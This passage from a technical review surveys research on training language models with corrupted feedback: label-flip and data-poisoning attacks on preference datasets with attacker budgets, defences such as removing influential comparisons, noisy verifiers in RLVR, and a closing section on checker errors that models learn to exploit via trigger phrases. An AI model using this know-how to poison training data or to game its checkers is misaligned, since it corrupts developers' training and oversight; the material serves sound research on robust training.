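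The learner's goal is to do well in bad episodes. It maximises its average reward over the worst share α of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.2, only the worst fifth counts. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret by this measure, on true rewards, is of order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. With α = 0.2, the first term is 2.2 times as large as for average reward and the second is five times as large. The flips do more harm because the adversary can concentrate them on the bad outcomes, each of which counts up to 1/α times as much as usual.

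The remaining factor, κ, is the smallest rate at which the preference probability changes with the reward gap. Raters almost always agree when one outcome is far better, so in those cases their labels give little information about the size of the gap. 1/κ is about 10 if gaps can be as large as 2, and about 150 if they can be as large as 5.

Ni and Lai tested the method on a small simulated task with nine strategies and four possible outcomes. Over 6,000 episodes, an adversary flipped 20 labels, either at random or in one of three deliberate ways. Average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 with weighting, and about twice as high, between 5,367 and 5,505, for a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally.

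The choice of attack changed the weighted method's regret by less than 4%, so most of the regret probably came from the method's caution. A third learner, which made no allowance for corruption, sometimes had lower regret than the other two. But it became confident in wrong estimates. With 80 flips, the true reward lay outside its range of plausible values in all ten trials. The experiment therefore supports weighting as a way to allow for corruption, but it doesn't show that allowing for so few flips improves performance.

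### How many labels an attacker needs

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds false comparisons to an existing dataset to make the learner adopt a policy the attacker has chosen. They derive upper and lower bounds on how many comparisons the attacker must add, both for RLHF with a reward model and for DPO. According to Yang and colleagues, the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

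Yang and colleagues study an attacker who can flip existing labels but can't add comparisons. In a test on real preference data, the attacker succeeded by flipping 7 of 50 labels. The trained policy was about 19 times as far from the policy trained on the original labels as from the policy the attacker wanted. In a larger test, the attacker reached the target with only 10 flips in 401 comparisons.

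These small numbers are consistent with the result about added data, because Yang and colleagues chose the flips first, defined the target as the policy those flips would produce, and then tested whether an attacker could find the flips. An attacker who starts with a particular target may need many more flips, or may find that no set of flips works.

In their theory, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips to reach a target policy exactly, where G is the strength with which the honest comparisons together pull the learner away from that policy. For a fixed target, if the dataset grows but its content stays similar, G grows roughly in proportion to the dataset's size, and so does the minimum number of flips.

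Flipping a label still has more effect than adding a false one, because it also removes an honest label. An attacker must flip 381 of the 1,000 labels or add 761 false ones to put the flattering answer ahead of the clear one. Both numbers are large compared with 1,000, but each is less than 2% of the full 50,000 comparisons.

An attacker who flips labels is limited to the comparisons raters happened to make, while one who adds data can write comparisons about anything. Flips also reinforce each other only if the comparisons involve similar differences between responses. If all flips push in the same direction, 100 of them can have up to 100 times the effect of the strongest one. If their directions are unrelated, they can have at most 10 times its effect. If the similarity between any two is at most 0.2, where 1 means the same direction, the limit is about 46 times. Yang and colleagues use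 such limits to prove that some targets cannot be reached with a given number of flips.

### Removing the most influential comparisons

In October 2026, the same researchers, Yang, Xu and Lai, used the constant effect of a flip to build a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their method scores each comparison by how far a flip would move the learner. The score depends only on how different the two responses are, so an attacker can't change it by flipping the label. If at most K labels may be false, the method removes the K comparisons with the highest scores before training. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

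Removing comparisons limits the damage that flips can do but also discards honest labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2 and the rest have a score of 0.5. Without a defence, 100 flips can shift the average pull on the learner by up to 100 × 2/1,000 = 0.2. After the method removes the top 100, flips can shift it by at most 100 × 0.5/900, or about 0.06. But losing honest comparisons can shift it by up to another 0.25, which brings the bound to 0.31, worse than the 0.2 without a defence. In general, the paper's simplest bound is never better than the one for ordinary DPO. The method helps if the comparisons it removes would have had roughly the same effect on the learner as the ones it keeps.

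Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. They trained simple policies on fixed text features, not full language models, and measured how far each diverged from a policy trained on honest labels. When the highest-scoring comparisons had their labels flipped, removal cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. This attack strongly favours the defence because it corrupts the comparisons that the method removes.

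The result was much weaker when the attacker chose flips to produce a target policy. An ordinary penalty on drift from the starting policy gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding removal lowered this only to 0.118. On three datasets, removal combined with that penalty did better than plain DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were false. With fewer false labels, the bias from the defence could outweigh its benefit. Developers also have to supply K. Setting it too low voids the guarantee, and setting it too high discards honest data unnecessarily.

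### Several imperfect sources

Developers often combine labels from crowd workers, experts and other AI models. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that receives one label from each of M sources in every episode. Each source's probability of preferring a response may differ from the ideal one, but these differences add up to at most ω over K episodes. Leaving out other factors, their algorithm's regret is of order

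$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega,$$

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Over 10,000 episodes with ω = 10, going from one source to 25 reduces this from 110 to 30. More sources average out random noise, but they don't reduce ω.

A learner that simply pools all the labels can do much worse. Shi and colleagues give a case where its regret is of order ω√K, which is 1,000 here. Small biases mislead it about which policies are worth trying, and it keeps choosing the wrong ones. Their algorithm prevents this by giving less weight to uncertain comparisons.

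Like a fixed budget C, a fixed ω rules out most lasting biases. If a rater is five percentage points too likely to choose the longer response every time, the differences add up to 500 over 10,000 episodes, far more than the 10 assumed above.

### When disagreement isn't error

All these methods assume one correct set of preferences. Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias and ambiguous context among the causes of incorrect labels, but a rater who wants something different from the majority may not be making a mistake.

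Suppose 70% of customers choose short answers over long ones 88% of the time, and the other 30%, who prefer long answers, choose short ones 12% of the time. Overall, short answers win 65% of comparisons. They would also win 65% if every customer chose them 88% of the time but 30% of the labels had flipped at random. A method that uses only the totals can't distinguish these cases, so it may remove real preferences as if they were errors.

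The removal affects the trained model. If the usual penalty on drift has a weight β of 1 and the model initially gives short and long answers equally often, training with the ordinary loss leads to short answers 65% of the time. With R³M and λ = 0.5, this rises to 73%. Correcting for a 30% flip rate raises it to 88%, as if no customers wanted long answers. R³M would also treat a dissenting minority the same way as corrupted labels, so its success with unaltered labels may not show that those labels are corrupted.

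Other defences discard different information. Uncertainty weighting gives less influence to comparisons between unusual responses, so it also down-weights honest labels from people with rare requests. Removing high-scoring comparisons discards those between very different responses, regardless of which response the raters preferred.

Shi and colleagues count any departure from a single ideal as imperfection, but they note that other researchers treat differing preferences as several valid objectives and try, for example, to protect the worst-off group or personalise the model. A method can also keep preferences separate and still guard against corruption. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate reward for each of several agents from data in which an attacker may have rewritten a share ε of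 the records. They then look for a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If the data cover every relevant direction, the error from corruption is roughly proportional to ε. With narrower coverage, it is proportional to √ε, which is ten times ε when ε = 0.01. Their agents are players in a shared environment, such as autonomous vehicles, not raters judging one assistant.

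To separate raters' preferences in this way, developers need to know who gave each label. If each customer compares 20 pairs, those who like short answers will choose them about 18 times and the others about twice. If random flips caused the disagreement instead, every customer would choose short answers about 13 times. But an attacker who controls 30% of the accounts and always votes for long answers would look much like an honest minority. To tell the two apart, developers need to know something about the raters besides their votes.

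## Random errors in automatic checkers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker replaces the rater. Differences in taste matter much less, because the answer to a mathematics problem, for example, is either right or wrong. But the checker can still misjudge an answer, and the training process has no way to detect when that happens.

### How often checkers are wrong

Checkers that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Huang and colleagues (2025) tested several such checkers and found that at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% in general science. Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these correct responses differed from the key only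 in language, format or notation.

A checker's error rate depends heavily on how developers configure it. Xin (2026) gave four configurations of common mathematics checkers the same rewritten answers, all provably equal to the answer key. The best configuration accepted 95.2% of them and the worst 53.8%. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Xin also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more.

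Unit tests tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong programs, because they try a program only on the inputs that somebody thought of. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accept 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejects. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer tests make mistakes too. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, Rajan (2026) searched for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure counts tasks, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary wrong patch passes. Of the tests that a language model wrote to close such gaps, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference patch.

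Model judges vary more. The survey gives both error rates for three checkers, from which J, or one minus the two rates, follows:

| Checker | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

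Even a formal proof checker doesn't eliminate errors. Lean, a widely used one, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the statement may not express the problem its author had in mind.

### What errors do to the reward

Suppose that, as with the careless supervisor earlier, errors depend only on chance and on whether the response is correct. Let ρ₀ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong response and ρ₁ the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct response then earns 1 − ρ₁ on average, and a wrong one earns ρ₀. If r is the true reward, 1 or 0, the average observed reward is

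$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho_0 + J\,r, \qquad J = 1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1.$$

For the supervisor, ρ₀ was 0.1 and ρ₁ was 0.2, so J was 0.7.

GRPO removes ρ₀ when it subtracts the group mean, and then divides by σ, the standard deviation of the observed rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. The speed of learning therefore depends on σ as well as J, and σ depends on which kind of error is more common.

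For a hard question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time, the difference in advantage is 4.6 with a perfect checker. If the checker rejects 30% of correct responses and makes no other errors, the difference is 3.8. If it instead accepts 30% of wrong responses, the difference is only 1.5, although J is 0.7 in both cases. Wrong responses are so common that undeserved rewards far outnumber deserved ones. For questions that the model answers correctly more than half the time, the formula shows that rejecting correct responses reduces the difference more than accepting wrong ones at the same rate.

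### Positive, zero and negative J

Rad and colleagues use this difference to work out where training leads. Let p be the share of the model's responses to a question that are wrong, and η the learning rate. In the simplest version of their model, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is positive, wrong responses die out, and checker errors affect only how fast this happens. With J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. If J is zero, the checker accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, and p drifts randomly. If J is negative, the checker accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, so wrong responses take over.

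This works only if the model sometimes answers correctly. If p starts at 1, there is no correct response to reward, so p stays at 1.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also changes the conclusion. Training then settles where the rewards' pull balances the penalty's, and a noisier checker weakens the rewards' pull. Suppose the model starts with half its responses wrong, and the penalty's weight is a tenth of the learning rate. In one version of the equation, the share of wrong responses settles at about 7% with a perfect checker and about 14% with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and more training doesn't close that gap.

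Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They took the verdicts of a test suite as correct and flipped them at random with chosen probabilities. There was no penalty on drift, and each result averages five runs of 1,410 steps. The score is the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Score after training |
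|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the prediction in every row. The runs stopped while the scores were still far apart, so the claim about the endpoint remains untested, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the curves would end. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. They suggest that the failing model may write longer responses, which hit the length limit and automatically score zero. This would add false negatives and push J down further.

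The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives did more harm. This is the opposite of what Rad and colleagues' equation predicts for late training, although they take it as support for that prediction. Once nearly all responses are correct, the remaining error shrinks like 1/t² if the checker never rejects a correct response and like 1/t if it sometimes does, so false positives should do less harm than false negatives. The tested model was far from that stage. On a question it answers correctly 15% of the time, the difference in advantage is 1.4 with the false negatives and 0.7 with the false positives, which matches the scores.

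A value of J measured before training may not last. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of judges without an answer key. The share of wrong responses these judges caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models they judged became stronger. At 17%, J is at most 0.17, even if the judge never rejects a correct response. The study didn't involve training, so how often J falls this far during RLVR is unknown.

### Correcting for known error rates

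If developers know the error rates, they can try to correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

The backward correction is the one already described for the careless supervisor, applied to each reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for an acceptance and −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14, for a rejection. The checker accepts a correct response with probability 0.8, so the corrected reward averages 1, which is the true reward. It accepts a wrong response with probability 0.1, so the corrected reward averages 0, which is again the true reward.

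GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction if the correction were applied first. If the checker accepts two of eight responses, accepted ones get an advantage of +1.73 and rejected ones −0.58. The correction changes the mean reward to 0.21 and the standard deviation to 0.62, but the advantages stay the same, because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and instead subtract the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group, then divide by a number that doesn't depend on the group.

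The shift by ρ₀ cancels again in the subtraction, so each advantage is the uncorrected difference divided by 0.7. If the error rates are the same for all responses, the correction only makes the steps larger relative to the penalty on drift and removes GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. Cai and colleagues compare it with ordinary GRPO, which keeps that division, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of knowing the error rates from the benefit of dropping the division.

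The forward correction keeps the reward unchanged but replaces each response's advantage with a weight. The weight is ρ₁ for an accepted response and ρ₁ − 1 for a rejected one, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J, for a wrong one. On average, training therefore pushes down wrong responses and has no direct effect on correct ones. Because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, the probability that wrong responses lose goes to correct ones.

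The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. Because it doesn't divide by J, it doesn't magnify random errors when J is small. It also learns from groups in which every response gets the same verdict. If the checker rejects all eight responses in a group, for example, the forward correction lowers the probability of all eight, while ordinary GRPO ignores the group.

Cai and colleagues also tested both methods with the wrong error rates. The backward correction got worse when they overestimated the errors, because it then divided by too small a number. The forward correction performed about the same when they set ρ₁ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. This is expected mathematically because changing ρ₁ adds the same constant to every weight, which doesn't affect the average update. The forward correction's success is therefore little evidence of how much an accurate estimate helps.

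With artificial errors at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, both corrections brought most models close to the results of training with correct rewards. In a harder test, the errors depended on the response's format. The checker accepted 20% of wrong responses, and it rejected 5% of correct responses in a standard format and 45% of those in an unusual one. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after training without a correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The fall is a problem for the simple theory, which predicts improvement because J was 0.75 for the standard format and 0.35 for the unusual one.

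Uncorrected errors also damaged abilities that the training didn't target. Training Llama-3.2-3B on noisy mathematics rewards lowered its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. Both corrections prevented this drop.

### Appeals to a second checker

Outside such experiments, developers have to estimate the false negative rate. Cai and colleagues do this by sending a random sample of rejected responses to a second checker, a small language model called TinyV. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,000 responses and rejects 600. The developers send 10% of the rejected responses, or 60, to TinyV, which marks 12 as correct. Dividing 12 by the sampling rate, as with randomly missing marks, gives an estimate of 120 wrongly rejected responses. The estimated false negative rate is then 120/(400 + 120), or about 23%.

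The estimate assumes that everything the rule-based checker accepts is correct, which is nearly true of such checkers in mathematics, and that TinyV is right. TinyV isn't a trusted source, so its own false positives inflate the estimate. ("Using scarce trusted feedback to correct an unreliable signal" deals with checks that developers can rely on.)

Cai and colleagues compared this with simpler uses of the same checkers. The scores are average accuracies on the six mathematics benchmarks:

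| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model judge | Rule plus appeals | Rule, appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker. Letting TinyV reverse rejections on appeal without the correction lowered accuracy for three of the four models, perhaps because it also reversed some correct rejections. The advantage was less consistent when each model had eight attempts at a problem, and two of the four did slightly worse with appeals and the correction than with the rule-based checker alone.

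Another option is to estimate the errors from the observed rewards. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) does this for control tasks in which rewards can take many values. An earlier method inverted a table of the probabilities that each reward turns into each other reward, but somebody had to supply the table. Chen and colleagues train a network to predict how the observed rewards are distributed in each situation, then shift each observed reward towards the most common value. Their methods achieved the highest return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. The approach relies on the true value being the most common one. If a checker accepts a certain kind of wrong answer most of the time, the network will learn that such answers are right.

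### When the reference answer is wrong

A flawless checker still gives wrong verdicts if the answer key is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372 of them (62%).

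These errors aren't random in the sense that the corrections require. If the key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct response to that question, so ρ₁ = 1 and J = −ρ₀. When the wrong key is an answer that the model never gives, J is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When it is a mistake that the model often makes, J is negative and training reinforces the mistake. For example, if 40% of the model's wrong responses match the key, J is −0.4. A correction that uses one error rate for the whole dataset can't reverse the sign for the affected questions alone.

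Zhu and Kang tested this kind of error in mathematics. They started from a dataset that earlier researchers had filled with supposedly wrong answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but eight of the 20 answers they checked were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one, and some correct answers were in a format that the equivalence check didn't recognise. They used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection to remove 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. They found no correct answers in a final sample of 100.

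The same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these problems than when trained on correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on newer competition problems. These scores were about the same as when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With more than one attempt per problem, the model trained on these problems scored up to 6.1 points lower than it had before training. Its average training reward was nevertheless 149% higher than with correct keys, because it already tended to give the answers in the wrong keys.

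The average loss across the benchmarks grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With 50% of the keys wrong, the forward correction and four other changes to GRPO did about as well as the basic method. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. The human errors in BIRD lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models.

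Random keys did the most damage. When Zhu and Kang used a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as each key, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. J is almost zero here, so the theory predicts drift in no consistent direction. GRPO's scaling may explain the decline. If a lucky guess is the only response accepted in a group of 16, it gets an advantage of +3.9, so rare chance matches strongly influence training.

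### How much noise training tolerates

Other studies sound more reassuring. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed every reward on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, by Plesner and colleagues (2026), makes a similar case in its title. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct keys with each model's most frequent wrong answer, and some models kept most of their gains when 70% of the keys were wrong. Yet El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found losses of up to 30.7 points from random flips. Gupta and Joshi report the figures for Lv, Plesner and El Mansouri and their colleagues:

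| Study | Errors | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All rewards reversed on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Loses 3.8 points |
| Lv and colleagues | The same on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Training collapses |
| Plesner and colleagues | Up to 15% of whole groups reversed | One code-writing model | Loses less than 2 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of single verdicts reversed | The same | Loses 3.0 to 4.7 points |
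| El Mansouri and colleagues | Single verdicts reversed at random | Several | Loses 0.2 to 30.7 points |
| Zhu and Kang | 50% of keys wrong | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Loses just over 3 points on MATH-500 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% of keys wrong | Qwen models, mathematics and science | Most gains remain |
| Rahman and colleagues | 50% of keys wrong | Llama models, mathematics and science | Gains shrink |

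Part of the disagreement is about wording. Lv and colleagues call a loss of 3.8 points robustness, while Zhu and Kang call a loss of just over 3 points a failure to compensate for noise. Both descriptions can be true of the same run, because Lv and colleagues emphasize how much the model improves from its starting point and Zhu and Kang emphasize how far it falls short of training on clean data.

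**The kind of error.** When 40% of questions have reversed rewards, J is −1 on those questions and +1 on the rest, so it averages 0.2. The model can still improve overall, because what it learns on one question partly carries over to others. At 50% the average is zero, and Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing. A wrong answer key does less harm than a full reversal, because most wrong responses don't match the key either and are still marked wrong.

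The effect of checker errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single responses. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and the checker reverses every verdict, all eight still get the same reward and the group has no effect. If it reverses only one verdict, that response gets an advantage of +2.6 despite being wrong. When 10% of verdicts are reversed independently, 57% of the groups that should have been unanimous get mixed rewards. That may be why Plesner and colleagues found scattered errors more harmful than group-wide ones.

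Lv and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B don't fit the averages, since training collapsed even though J was 0.4. Rahman and colleagues attribute such differences between models to what each model learned before RLVR. Qwen models, which had seen much more mathematics, tolerated many wrong answer keys in mathematics and science. On graph problems, which are rare in training data, even Qwen2.5-Math-7B got worse once half the keys were wrong.

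In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong answer keys, which suggests that the model memorised the answers. A judge model also found that Llama's written reasoning often didn't support its correct answers. Rahman and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-3B further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text (a token is a word or part of one), followed by 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. It then improved under RLVR even when 70% of the keys were wrong. The same preparation without the reasoning helped much less.

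Their results probably understate the harm somewhat. They trained only on problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, which excludes those it never solved. If some of the "wrong" answer keys were right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, the true error rate was also below 70%.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a penalty on drift and without GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. When the number of passes is fixed, slower learning leads to a lower final score. The penalty also lowers the score that longer training could reach. Restoring the limit on updates recovered about six points in a short test, so the largest losses may partly reflect the unusual set-up.

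These studies don't establish how much error training can tolerate from a real checker, because real errors are rarely so random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before. If a judge makes both kinds of error equally often, 81% accuracy means J = 0.62, which should be high enough for the model to improve. The model likely got worse because the judges' mistakes followed patterns in the responses, a problem covered in "Checker errors that a model learns to exploit".

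### Gains from random rewards

If the checker's verdicts are random, J is zero and the model should learn nothing. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2026) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

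Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a token's probability. If an update can multiply a probability by at most 1.2, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token at 0.9 is not held back, because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Clipping therefore restricts rare choices more than common ones, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing something like computer code, which happens to work well on these problems. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, clipping has no effect when updates are very small, so this explanation requires fairly large ones.

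**Contamination.** Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Training with random rewards might therefore bring out remembered answers without improving the model's reasoning. On a new benchmark that the model can't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

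**Model strength.** In *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026), Chen and colleagues calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything. They also find that random rewards improve models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen models alone can't explain. They argue that whether random rewards help depends on how strong the model already is.

The results on AIME 2025 and the new benchmark suggest that contamination is the main reason for the large gain on MATH-500, but they don't show that it is the only cause of such gains. The three groups used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so their results don't rule each other out.

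Shao and colleagues claim that wrong keys can raise accuracy by up to 24 points. Zhu and Kang's cleaned dataset explains part of that gain, since some of the keys were right. Their box experiment suggests that another part comes from the model learning to present its answers in the expected form. Such effects are hard to separate from real learning in most of this literature. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

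## Checker errors that a model learns to exploit

Random checker errors stay equally common throughout training, because nothing in a response makes them more likely. Other errors have a trigger, such as a certain phrase, that a model can learn to produce. These errors become more common as the model learns the trigger, as with the assistant's undeserved marks earlier.

### How a rare error takes over

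Suppose a model makes an honest attempt at a question in 99% of its responses, and half of those attempts are correct. The other 1% of responses are wrong but contain a trigger that the checker always accepts. The checker makes no other mistakes, so an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.5 and a trigger response gets a reward of 1.

Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of response by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The odds of a trigger response then grow by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, every round:

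| Round | Trigger responses | Observed reward | Correct responses | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.51 | 50% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.55 | 45% | 0.80 |
| 9 | 48% | 0.74 | 26% | 0.35 |
| 18 | 99% | 0.99 | 1% | 0.01 |

An audit before training would find that the checker accepts only 2% of wrong responses. J also stays above zero throughout, so by Rad and colleagues' theory wrong responses should die out. The theory fails here because it assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass the checker.

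The trigger spreads only while it earns more reward than honest attempts do, so its final share of responses depends on how quickly honest attempts improve. If their failure rate halves every three rounds, trigger responses level off at about 10%. If it halves every ten rounds, they reach about 95%. The model also has to produce the trigger at least once before training can reinforce it. If the trigger appears in one response in a million, a run of 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

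### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens in general. They assume a fixed checker that never rejects a correct response, and they treat training as a smooth climb towards higher observed reward. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. This share grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

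Here $s_G$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a correct response, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises that log-probability fastest. $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the corresponding gradients for accepted errors and rejected responses. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so accepted errors can speed up their own growth.

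Whether accepted errors become more common relative to correct responses depends heavily on what the model can adjust. If it has a separate setting for each of the three kinds of response, the condition reduces to q > 1/2. The checker rewards correct responses and accepted errors equally, so whichever is more common grows faster, and a rare error becomes rarer relative to correct responses. In the worked example, the model can choose between trying and using the trigger, but it can't choose to be correct. The first term is then zero, and accepted errors become more common relative to correct responses, however rare they are at first.

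Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, even if it contains every response, verdict and update. The record would be the same whether the accepted responses were right or wrong, because the checker would return the same verdicts. No correction based on that record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses, since the two could be exchanged without changing any verdict. This limit also applies to the usual penalty on drift. The proof resembles Everitt and colleagues' mirror-image argument, and the problem can be solved in the same way, by using information that the verdicts don't contain. For example, a person can read an empty response and know that it answers nothing.

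### Delay, plateau or collapse

To test such errors in real training, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, chose a task with answers that a program can check exactly: sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could therefore start from a perfect checker, add one known error at a time, and track the true reward alongside the observed one. They trained two small models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, sampling four responses to each of 64 questions per step. The scores are the percentage of correct answers to 500 new sums:

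| What the checker does wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
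| Accepts any response that names a certain programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models learned to avoid the rejected format and then improved almost as if the checker were perfect. OLMo3-7B, with half its correct answers rejected, was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped, so the errors may have done more than delay its learning.

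By about step 50, the checker that accepted near misses was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Almost all responses to a question then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. The polite word had a similar effect, because the models learned to put it before mostly correct working.

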